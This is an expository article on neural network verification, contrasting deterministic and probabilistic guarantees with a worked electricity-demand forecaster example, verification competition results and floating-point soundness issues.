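# Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees for neural networks, including probabilistic forecasting models

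## Networks, specifications and forecasts that are distributions

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic units. A computer adjusts the numbers inside it until the function fits a collection of examples. Neural networks recognise speech and images, help doctors diagnose disease, drive cars, and forecast the weather and electricity demand. A large network has millions of these numbers or more, none of them set by hand, so an engineer who reads them learns little about how the network will behave on an unfamiliar input. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a trained network has a precisely stated property. If they succeed, they produce a certificate, which is a guarantee together with the assumptions on which it rests.

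Deterministic guarantees prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The term "probabilistic guarantee" covers several different kinds of result, in which a probability appears either in the claim or in the confidence behind it. Weakening "always" to "with probability 99.9%" can make it possible to verify much larger networks, but the remaining 0.1% may include the very inputs that an attacker would choose or a freak storm would produce. Does this tradeoff change when the network's own output is a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain? The probability in a forecast and the probability attached to a guarantee are different quantities, and confusing them may be why a probabilistic model seems to call for a probabilistic guarantee.

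### A network as a fixed function

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a feedforward network as a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A layer consists of a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, and it maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b). A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU layer applies this function to each entry of Ax + b. The last layer usually omits ReLU so that the output can be negative.

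Training changes A and b; afterwards they are constants. Apart from rounding, the same input then always gives the same output, and one can reason about the network as about any other formula. One of Bollig's examples has two inputs and three ReLU units:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ whenever x₁ is larger, so the network computes the maximum of its two inputs for all real inputs. The proof is short because someone chose the weights to be 1, 0 and −1. Training produces many weights like 0.33 and −1.03, so nobody can see at a glance what function the network computes.

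In regression, the last layer outputs a number, such as a price or a temperature. In classification, it outputs one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Designers often pass the scores x₁, …, xₙ through the softmax function, which divides each e^(xᵢ) by the sum of all the e^(xⱼ) to give positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax never changes which score is highest, so a proof about the predicted class can use the raw scores.

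### Specifications and perturbations

A proof of this kind can establish a relation between a network's inputs and outputs, but not that the network is correct in the everyday sense. As Bollig remarks, it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a specification is a pair of conditions (Φ, Ψ), where Φ defines a set of inputs and Ψ is the property that the output must have. The network N meets the specification if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ. Bollig's examples include a fairness specification, under which a loan decision must stay the same if only the applicant's gender or ethnicity changes, and an equivalence specification, under which a small network must agree with a larger one on a whole set of inputs so that it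 can safely replace the larger one.

The most common specification for verifiers is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change the answer. Such a change is called a perturbation, and its size is measured by a norm. All inputs within distance ε of a given input x₀ form a norm ball of radius ε. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes the three norms in common use. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. For an input with two coordinates, the ball is a diamond under ℓ₁, a circle under ℓ₂ and a square under ℓ∞. A radius means little without its norm, because the same perturbation has different sizes under different norms. For example, adding 0.1 to both coordinates makes a perturbation of size 0.2 in ℓ₁, about 0.14 in ℓ₂ and 0.1 in ℓ∞.

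*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines a classifier's margin h(x) as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is robust on a ball if h(x) > 0 for every x in it. Because this condition covers every point in the ball, it is the same whether a perturbation comes from a noisy sensor or from an attacker who knows every weight.

The field's annual competition has turned these ideas into a standard file format. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a competition problem as a network, a specification and a time limit. The file describes a violation of the property, meaning an allowed input whose output breaks the condition. A verifier proves the property by proving that no such input exists. If it finds one instead, anybody can check the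 counterexample by running the network once.

### Why passing tests is not a certificate

That check can refute a statement about every input with a single bad input, but it can't prove the statement, even with a million good ones. When two verifiers disagree, the competition's rules put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, because it can produce the bad input.

Bollig gives a second network of the same shape as the maximum network, but with weights of the kind that training produces. It returns 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93), which suggests that it computes the maximum with a small error. But at (−5, −5) all three ReLU units output zero, so the network returns only its final bias of 0.07, while the maximum is −5.

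Adversarial attacks test a network more thoroughly than checking three inputs. They start from random points in the ball and move step by step in the direction that shrinks the margin. To measure how much even a strong attack can miss, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks, with between 10 and 75 inputs each, to classify almost everything in certain balls correctly but fail at one chosen point near the edge of each ball. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 were missed by both AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and a gradient search with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each. In two of the networks, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input they could find was 0.00026 in balls of radius 0.5 and 0.00073 in balls of radius 0.2. Because these networks are artificial, the results do not show how often ordinary networks have such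 faults, but they do prove that a network can pass a very thorough search and still violate its specification.

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on the type of model used in Google's GenCast. By changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, with perturbations statistically indistinguishable from natural noise, the attack can fabricate hurricanes, heat waves and intense rainfall in the forecast. GenCast is among the most accurate weather models of its generation, but accuracy is an average over the inputs that happen to occur and doesn't limit how wrong a forecast can be on a deliberately chosen input.

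Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as estimating a network's robustness from opposite sides. An attack gives an upper bound, because it may miss a counterexample, while a sound verifier, one that never certifies a false statement, gives a lower bound. Tests on randomly drawn inputs support a weaker claim about how large a share of inputs is likely to fail, which is one kind of probabilistic guarantee.

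### Forecasts that are distributions

A point forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand is one number, while a probabilistic forecaster maps past data to a probability distribution over future values. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) write the forecaster as a function f that maps a series of observations x to a distribution f(x). This function is fixed, like any other network, so the same past observations give the same distribution.

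NIST's *Related Distributions*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, defines the cumulative distribution function as F(x) = Pr[X ≤ x], the probability that the outcome X is at most x. The quantile at level α is the value x for which F(x) = α. The exceedance probability of a threshold x is 1 − F(x), the probability that the outcome is above x. In an example from the US National Weather Service, the 75th percentile of snowfall at some location is six inches. This means that the quantile at level 0.75 is six inches, F(6) = 0.75, and the exceedance probability of six inches is 25%.

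People who must keep a quantity within a limit tend to ask for exceedance probabilities. AEMO's *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026), the ten-year outlook of Australia's energy market operator, presents maximum demand at exceedance probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The 10% figure is the level that demand is expected to reach or exceed one year in ten, which is the quantile at level 0.9.

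Networks can represent distributions in several forms, and the form determines how easily one can compute an exceedance probability. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. In the simplest, the network outputs the parameters of a known family, such as the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian. DeepAR, a widely used forecaster, does this for real-valued data and uses a different family for counts. Its last layer contains a function that keeps σ positive. For a Gaussian, the probability of exceeding a threshold c is 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designer must fix the distribution's shape in advance, but real demand may have two peaks or a heavier tail.

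Other networks output a set of quantiles, such as those at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, without assuming a shape for the distribution. They are trained with the pinball loss, which weights errors by direction. At level 0.9, an outcome one unit above the predicted quantile incurs nine times the loss of an outcome one unit below. A finite set of quantiles doesn't fully specify the distribution. If the quantile at level 0.5 is 3 and the quantile at level 0.9 is 5, the forecast only bounds the probability of exceeding 4 between 0.1 and 0.5. Besher and colleagues also warn of quantile crossing, where separately estimated quantiles come out in the wrong order and so don't describe a valid distribution.

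A third group of models produces random samples, each of them one possible future. An autoregressive model draws a value for tomorrow, treats it as an observation, draws a value for the day after, and so on. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps until a plausible future remains. GenCast combines both methods. Diffusion models offer no exact way to compute the probability density of an outcome, so a user who wants the probability of exceeding a threshold runs the model many times and counts. If 12 of 1,000 runs end above the threshold, the estimate is 1.2%, with some sampling error. DeepAR gives an explicit distribution for the next step but relies on samples for later steps, so probabilities estimated from those samples also have sampling error.

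### A forecaster small enough to work by hand

The following forecaster has an explicit Gaussian output. Its inputs are two scaled load readings, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The network computes

μ = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b)

The first layer has a weight matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and applies ReLU. The second layer adds the two results, and all biases are zero. The forecast of tomorrow's scaled demand is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and capacity is 4 on the same scale. The readings therefore change only the forecast's mean, and the probability that demand exceeds capacity is 1 − Φ(4 − μ).

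| a | b | a + b | a − b | μ | Probability that demand exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.00135 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.00256 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.00069 |

At (0.5, 0.2) both sums are positive, so b cancels and μ is 2a. Raising a by 0.1, a perturbation of size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, moves the mean only from 1.0 to 1.2 but nearly doubles the probability of exceeding capacity, because capacity lies far in the tail of the bell curve. At (0.2, −0.6) the first sum is negative, so its ReLU unit outputs zero and the mean of 0.8 comes from the second unit alone.

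A grid operator might want the exceedance probability to stay below a chosen limit, say 5%, for every allowed pair of readings (a, b). This is an ordinary specification whose property is a bound on a probability. Its input set is the square of all allowed pairs, which is also the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). The probabilities in all three rows of the table are well below 5%, but those rows test only three of the infinitely many points in the square.

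## Guarantees that hold for every input in a set

To cover the whole square, the grid operator needs one argument that applies to all of its points. Write f for the network, X for the input set and P for the property. A deterministic guarantee is a proof of the statement

for all x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

For the small forecaster, X is the square and P is the 5% limit on the probability of exceeding capacity. That probability, 1 − Φ(4 − μ), rises with μ and reaches 5% at about μ = 2.355. The operator can therefore ignore the bell curve and try to prove that μ < 2.355 everywhere in the square.

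This turns verification into an optimization problem of finding the largest μ over the set and comparing it with the limit. Li and colleagues formulate robustness the same way, as finding the smallest margin in the ball and checking that it is positive.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false statement. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it returns "proved" or "refuted" in every case. Solving the optimization problem exactly gives a complete verifier. Many verifiers compute only an upper bound on the largest μ, which is faster and still sound. With the threshold at 2.355, an upper bound of 2.3 proves the property, but with a bound of 2.6 the verifier has to return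 "unknown" because the true maximum could lie on either side of the threshold.

### Three bounds for one forecaster

Bound propagation computes guaranteed ranges for each layer from those of the previous layer. In its simplest form, interval arithmetic, each range is a lower and an upper bound. Since a and b lie between −1 and 1, both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2. ReLU turns each of these ranges into 0 to 2, and adding the two gives 0 ≤ μ ≤ 4. The bound is correct but useless to the operator, because at μ = 4 the probability of exceeding capacity is 50%.

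The bound is loose because the two units can't both reach 2. The first needs b = 1 and the second needs b = −1. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't record that both depend on the same b.

A linear relaxation keeps that connection by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Using this line for both units gives

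μ ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

Now b cancels, as it should, but the bound is still too high because the line overestimates the units' outputs. At (1, 0), for instance, both units output 1, but the line gives 1.5 for each. Where a later layer has negative weights, a verifier also needs a line below the graph. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works, and choosing good slopes is a large part of what modern verifiers do.

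The third step splits the square by the sign of a + b, because ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero. Where a + b ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0, and the line for the second unit gives μ ≤ (a − b)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. Where a + b ≥ 0, the first unit outputs a + b, but with the line for the second unit the bound still reaches 3 at (1, 1), so the step splits this half again by the sign of a − b. Where a − b ≥ 0, μ equals 2a, and where a − b ≤ 0, it equals a + b. Neither can exceed 2. The network outputs 2 at (1, 0), so the maximum is exactly 2.

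| Method | Upper bound on μ | Resulting bound on the probability | Proves the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | 50% | No |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | 15.9% | No |
| Splitting on both signs | 2 | 2.3% | Yes |

The operator now has a proof that covers infinitely many pairs of readings. The procedure, called branch and bound, computes a bound for each part and splits the part further if the bound isn't good enough. If the search finds an input that violates the property, it can stop and return that input as a counterexample. Verifiers can also split the input set instead of the signs of the units, and the same splitting can measure what share of the inputs violates a property.

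### Why exact verification is hard

Two ReLU units have at most four combinations of signs, and m units can have up to 2^m. Good bounds often settle many combinations at once, as they did for the half with a + b ≤ 0. No known method avoids exponential time on every network, and there is strong reason to think none exists.

A small network can encode a logical formula made of clauses such as "p or not q or r", where each variable is 1 for true or 0 for false. For this clause, the unit ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out fractional values, the network also includes the term x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, which can be zero only if some assignment satisfies every clause. Proving that the output is always positive therefore proves that the formula has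 no solution.

Deciding whether such formulas have solutions is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but most computer scientists believe that no method can always find one quickly, because it could then be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Verification has the same difficulty. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but finding one, or showing that none exists, may take exponentially long.

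*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, the same shape as the forecaster, whatever region of inputs the specification covers. This result requires the number of inputs to grow. With one hidden layer and only two inputs, m units divide the plane into at most about m² pieces, which a computer can check one by one. For deeper networks, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units in each layer.

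*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that exact verification remains hard after a small random amount is added to every weight, so the difficulty doesn't depend on precisely chosen weights. A fast method for these perturbed networks would yield fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP.

For a network with l layers of width w, Li and colleagues give running times for two approximate methods, proportional to lw² for interval arithmetic and lw³ for common linear relaxations. Complete methods have a worst case of 2^(lw). But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius within a constant factor of the true one, so on some networks any such verifier will certify far too small a radius.

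### How far verifiers get in practice

These theorems are about the worst case. The best source of evidence on networks that people want to verify is the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 problems, called instances, often with a time limit of around 100 seconds.

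Tools gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and received nothing for an unsettled instance, so a guess raised a tool's expected score only if it had a better than 93.75% chance of being right. The organisers scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100 points, making 2,400 the highest possible total. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won with 2,344. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third with 1,813.6. The best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

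α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This figure depends heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, whose tiny networks supply almost a third of all instances. Without it, the share is 91%. Results for individual benchmarks vary more:

| Benchmark | Kind of network | Parameters | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (classifying sentences) | Fully connected | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
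| ACAS Xu (avoiding aircraft collisions) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet-16 (classifying photographs) | Convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| ml4acopf (power flow in a grid) | ReLU, sigmoid and trigonometric functions | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 98.6% |
| TinyImageNet (classifying images) | Convolutional, residual | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (classifying images) | Convolutional, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
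| ViT (classifying images) | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Network size alone explains little of the difference in these results. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, including some properties that let every pixel change, but couldn't resolve 77 of 200 instances on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The designers of the last three benchmarks had removed cases that a simple linear bound could prove, so the percentages aren't success rates for ordinary images.

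One set of runs comes closer to such a rate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, took six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 tasks timed out, with a high of 14.3% for one network. The standard-width network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, classified 83.5% of the images correctly. The verifier proved it robust on 66.0% of the images, against changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range in each colour value. Timeouts can account for at most 6.6 points of that 17.5-point gap. The verifier found real counterexamples for the rest, so faster verification would not fully close the gap. At 8/255, the same design classified 57.2% of the images correctly and was proved robust on 35.5%.

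A proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't rule out bugs in the program that implements it. The organisers recorded how many results were incorrect or missing a counterexample, and found 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN, and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. Another tool, SobolBox, returned "proved" for 204 instances after estimating the range of outputs from samples. Those verdicts aren't deterministic guarantees, and its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

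The competition can detect a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full points because nobody refuted any of them. That score doesn't show that all 200 proofs were valid. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. *TorchLean* (2026) takes this approach. An outside solver may produce the bounds, but the proof assistant Lean checks them against the same description of the network that the computer runs.

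### Real numbers and computer numbers

A correct proof may apply to a slightly different function from the one in use, because most verifiers assume that the network computes with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and need rounding after almost every operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of operations. In the usual 64-bit format, computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The result can also depend on the precision, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

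Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used these sums in an attack. They gave an image classifier an extra unit that computes such a sum to detect the precision or the order of operations, and they connected this unit to a hidden mechanism that changes the predicted class. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run on a single graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

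All eight verifiers they tested, including a predecessor of the competition's winner, detected the second backdoor but missed the one triggered by precision. They also missed a harder version triggered by the order of operations, which none of the tested computer set-ups activated. Each verifier was sound in theory because its bounds contained the real-number output, but those bounds don't have to contain the output a particular machine computes. If the machine always uses one known order, interval arithmetic that follows the same order and rounding is sound for it, but graphics processors often change the order between runs.

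Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that bounds how fast the margin can change as the input moves. It certifies an image if the margin is larger than this bound multiplied by the radius. For three normally trained networks that nobody had tampered with, Murray found false certificates, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search among ordinary digital images found none at the radii people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3.

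Murray then added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of one network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were now demonstrably false. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. Rounding therefore seems to be a serious concern mainly when a network comes from an untrusted source.

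Murray repairs this by computing how far rounding could move the output anywhere in the ball and requiring the margin to exceed that amount as well. The check still takes milliseconds per image and removes few certificates on most of the networks tested, but it covers only fully connected networks with simple activation functions. Another option is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average the tools gave a correct answer for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than a single layer.

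Rounding also complicates the competition's rule that a valid counterexample settles a dispute. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance. Suppose a tool returns the input (1.00005, 0), where μ is 2.0001, as a counterexample to μ ≤ 2 for the forecaster. The property holds on the whole square and this input lies just outside it, but a tolerance of 0.0001 would have made the counterexample valid. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct.

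In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they ran the network on it themselves with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property with no tolerance, the counterexample was valid and could count against tools that had returned "proved". If the output violated it only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the result could not count against other tools. The organisers' run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a case very close to the boundary could come out differently on another machine. This hardly matters for the forecaster, because the gap between the proved maximum of 2 and 2.355 is much larger than any rounding error in so small a network.

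### Inputs outside the set and properties nobody stated

A larger risk for the operator is a reading outside the square. If a heat wave pushes a to 1.3 while b is 0, μ is 2.6 and the probability of exceeding capacity is 8.1%. The certificate is still true, but it doesn't cover this reading. Somebody has to choose the set before the proof begins, and a set small enough to verify may be much smaller than the range of conditions in which the network will operate. In MetaRoom, a competition benchmark, the specifications allow a robot's camera to move by only around a hundredth of a millimetre. Robustness certificates for test images are similarly limited. Each covers the ball around one image, so a new photograph needs a new proof.

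The property can also be too narrow. A forecaster that outputs μ = 0 for every pair of readings always gives a 0.003% probability of exceeding capacity. It meets the operator's specification by a much wider margin than the original, even for readings outside the square, and is perfectly robust. But its forecasts are worthless because μ doesn't follow demand. The specification didn't require that, so a proof that the forecaster meets it doesn't show that the forecasts are useful. Some requirements don't fit the form "for all x in X, P(f(x)) holds". Bollig gives the example of a network that controls a machine, where the requirement may be that a quantity which crosses a critical threshold soon falls back below it. Proving that takes a model of the machine over time as well as the network.

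## The four places where probability can enter a guarantee

Suppose the operator lowers the limit on the probability of exceeding capacity from 5% to 1%. The mean μ must then stay at or below 1.674. No verifier can prove this for the whole square, because μ is 2 at (1, 0). The operator may settle for a guarantee that holds "with high probability" instead of "always", but that phrase has no exact meaning until somebody says what is random. It could be the readings, the model, the samples a verifier draws, or the data behind the model.

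### Four sentences and their formulas

In the formulas below, x ∼ D means x is a random draw from the distribution D, and δ is the largest violation probability the guarantee allows.

When the input is random, the guarantee is that an input drawn from D has the property with probability at least 1 − δ:

Pr over x ∼ D [ P(f(x)) holds ] ≥ 1 − δ

This formula contains no "for all", so it can hold even if some inputs are bad, as long as D gives them little probability. If all pairs in the square are equally likely, the pairs with μ above 1.674 make up 8.8% of it, so the forecaster meets the 1% limit with probability 91.2%. This probability depends on D. On days when a is always above 0.9 and b stays between −0.5 and 0.5, μ is above 1.8 and the forecaster breaks the limit every time.

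One way to protect against a wrong D is to cover many distributions. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) requires the property to hold for every distribution in a stated set. This reduces to the formula above when the set has one member, and to the deterministic guarantee when the set consists of distributions that each put all their probability on a single input.

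Some properties are defined only over a distribution of inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) verifies a fairness rule that requires a network's approval rate for disadvantaged applicants to be at least, say, 80% of its rate for advantaged ones. No single applicant can break this rule, so it is not a weaker version of a guarantee that holds for every input.

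When the model's output is random, the guarantee is that for every input in X, an outcome drawn from the model's output distribution lies in a safe set S with probability at least 1 − δ:

for all x in X: Pr over y ∼ f(x) [ y is in S ] ≥ 1 − δ

The operator's original specification has this form, where S is all demand up to 4 and δ is 5%. Branch and bound proved that it holds without exception. The formula also applies to networks with internal randomness, such as Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of being fixed, and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, which switch off randomly chosen units on every run.

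When the verifier draws random samples, the guarantee is that, whatever the network and the input set, the verifier certifies a false statement with probability at most α:

for all f and X: Pr over the samples [ the verifier certifies a false statement ] ≤ α

The statement is true or false before the sampling starts, and only the verifier's answer is random. The confidence level is 1 − α, and drawing more samples usually allows a smaller α.

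When the data are random, a different data set would have led to a different model or certificate. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) learns a certificate from N sampled trajectories of a system. The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − β over the choice of those N trajectories, a new trajectory z satisfies the certificate's condition with probability at least 1 − δ:

Pr over the N trajectories [ Pr over z [ the condition holds for z ] ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − β

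The inner probability is over the next case, and the outer one is over the random draw of the data, which may be unrepresentative. More computing time can't add records of last winter's demand, and the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Coverage guarantees for forecast ranges also depend on random data, but they usually combine the draw of the data and the draw of the next case into one probability.

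### The order of "for all" and "with probability"

A randomised version of the forecaster shows why the order matters. On each run it tosses a coin, switches off one of its two ReLU units and doubles the output of the other. Its mean is 2·ReLU(a + b) on heads and 2·ReLU(a − b) on tails. These two means average to the original μ.

Under the 5% limit, the mean may be at most 2.355. Heads breaks the limit at (1, 1), where the mean is 4, and tails breaks it at (1, −1). No pair in the square breaks it both ways, because a + b and a − b would both have to exceed 1.17, and so would their average, which is a. This gives two results:

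for all x in X: Pr over the coin [ the limit holds at x ] ≥ 1/2

Pr over the coin [ for all x in X: the limit holds at x ] = 0

If the operator tosses the coin for every forecast, any given pair of readings breaks the limit at most half the time. If the operator tosses it once and keeps the resulting network, that network is certain to break the limit for some pair of readings, and an attacker can search for that pair.

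Research on Bayesian neural networks uses both orders. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) put the probability outside and ask how likely a random draw of the weights is to be safe on the whole input set. This probability can't exceed the probability of safety at the worst single input, since a draw that is safe everywhere is also safe there. Berrada and colleagues put "for all" outside. They argue that this suits practice better, because users of Bayesian neural networks average predictions over the distribution of weights rather than relying on one draw.

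The order also determines what a confidence level covers. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a procedure that can return a radius for an image. The probability that it returns a radius within which some perturbation changes that answer is at most 0.1%. Here "for all perturbations" is inside the probability, so the 99.9% confidence level covers every perturbation within the radius at once.

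The probability applies to each image separately, not to all images at once. Cohen and his co-authors ran the procedure on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. If each run has a 0.1% chance of giving a false certificate, the chance of at least one among the 500 is 39%. They also derive a correction that turns the number of certificates into a lower bound on the share of images that are robust. For 500 images and 99.9% confidence, it lowers the share by only about one percentage point. The total is therefore reliable, although nobody can tell which certificates, if any, are false.

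### One name for different guarantees

"Probabilistic verification" at 99.9% can mean different things in different papers. In the survey by Li and colleagues, a verifier is probabilistic if it returns "not verified" with probability at least 1 − α whenever the ball contains a counterexample, so the claim still covers every point in the ball.

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a different problem, deciding whether the output for a random input lies in a safe set with at least a chosen probability. A separate number gives the confidence in the answer. At 99.9%, a certificate in the survey's sense allows no bad inputs but had up to a 0.1% chance of being issued wrongly, whereas a certificate in SAVER's sense can be true even if up to one input in a thousand is bad.

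Authors also label the same method differently. Li and colleagues list randomized smoothing as probabilistic, while *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes it as a probabilistic method with deterministic guarantees. Both descriptions are defensible. Given the exact probability of each answer under noise, the theorem behind smoothing gives a radius within which the most common answer can't change, with no chance of error. But nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates them from samples, which introduces α.

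"Probabilistic robustness" has at least two meanings. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it as the share of random perturbations of an input that leave the network's output unchanged. Zhao points out that smoothing uses random noise but doesn't measure this share, because it aims to certify a radius within which no perturbation changes the output. Zhao also covers a global version that averages the share over all inputs. This average can be 99% even if 1% of inputs fail under every perturbation.

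*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) instead uses "probabilistic robustness" to mean the probability, over random weights, that every input in a set is safe. Other papers call this quantity "probabilistic safety" or "adversarial robustness". It can differ greatly from Zhao's share of safe inputs. If every draw of the weights leaves a tiny region of unsafe inputs, Zhao's share may be 99.9% for each draw, while the probability that all inputs are safe is zero.

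### The claim and its backing

The usual contrast between deterministic and probabilistic guarantees hides these differences. A recent example is *HCC+* (2026), which bounds errors in attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly a language model draws on each part of its input. It contrasts deterministic guarantees with probabilistic ones, which it says hold with high probability over a random draw and don't rule out adversarial inputs.

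That is correct if the randomness is in the inputs, but wrong for randomized smoothing. A true smoothing certificate covers every perturbation in the ball, including the one an attacker would choose. The uncertainty comes from the verifier's own samples, which the attacker doesn't control.

The contrast merges two separate questions. One is whether the claim is that the property always holds or that it holds with a stated probability. The other is whether a proof backs the claim or random samples do, with a confidence level. Boetius and colleagues make the second distinction when they divide algorithms that verify probabilities into "sound" ones, whose proofs are always valid, and "probably sound" ones, whose proofs are valid only with a preset probability. Each claim can have either backing, which gives four combinations:

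| Claim | Backed by a proof | Backed by samples, with a confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| The property holds for every input in the set | Branch and bound, as in α,β-CROWN | Randomized smoothing, as in Cohen and colleagues |
| The property holds with a stated probability | Branch and bound that adds up probabilities, as in Boetius and colleagues | Testing random inputs, as in Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues |

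A probability over inputs is part of the claim, while one over the verifier's samples is part of the backing. Guarantees from random data can involve both, as in the nested formula. A guarantee in the top row stays there even if the property itself contains a probability, such as the operator's 5%.

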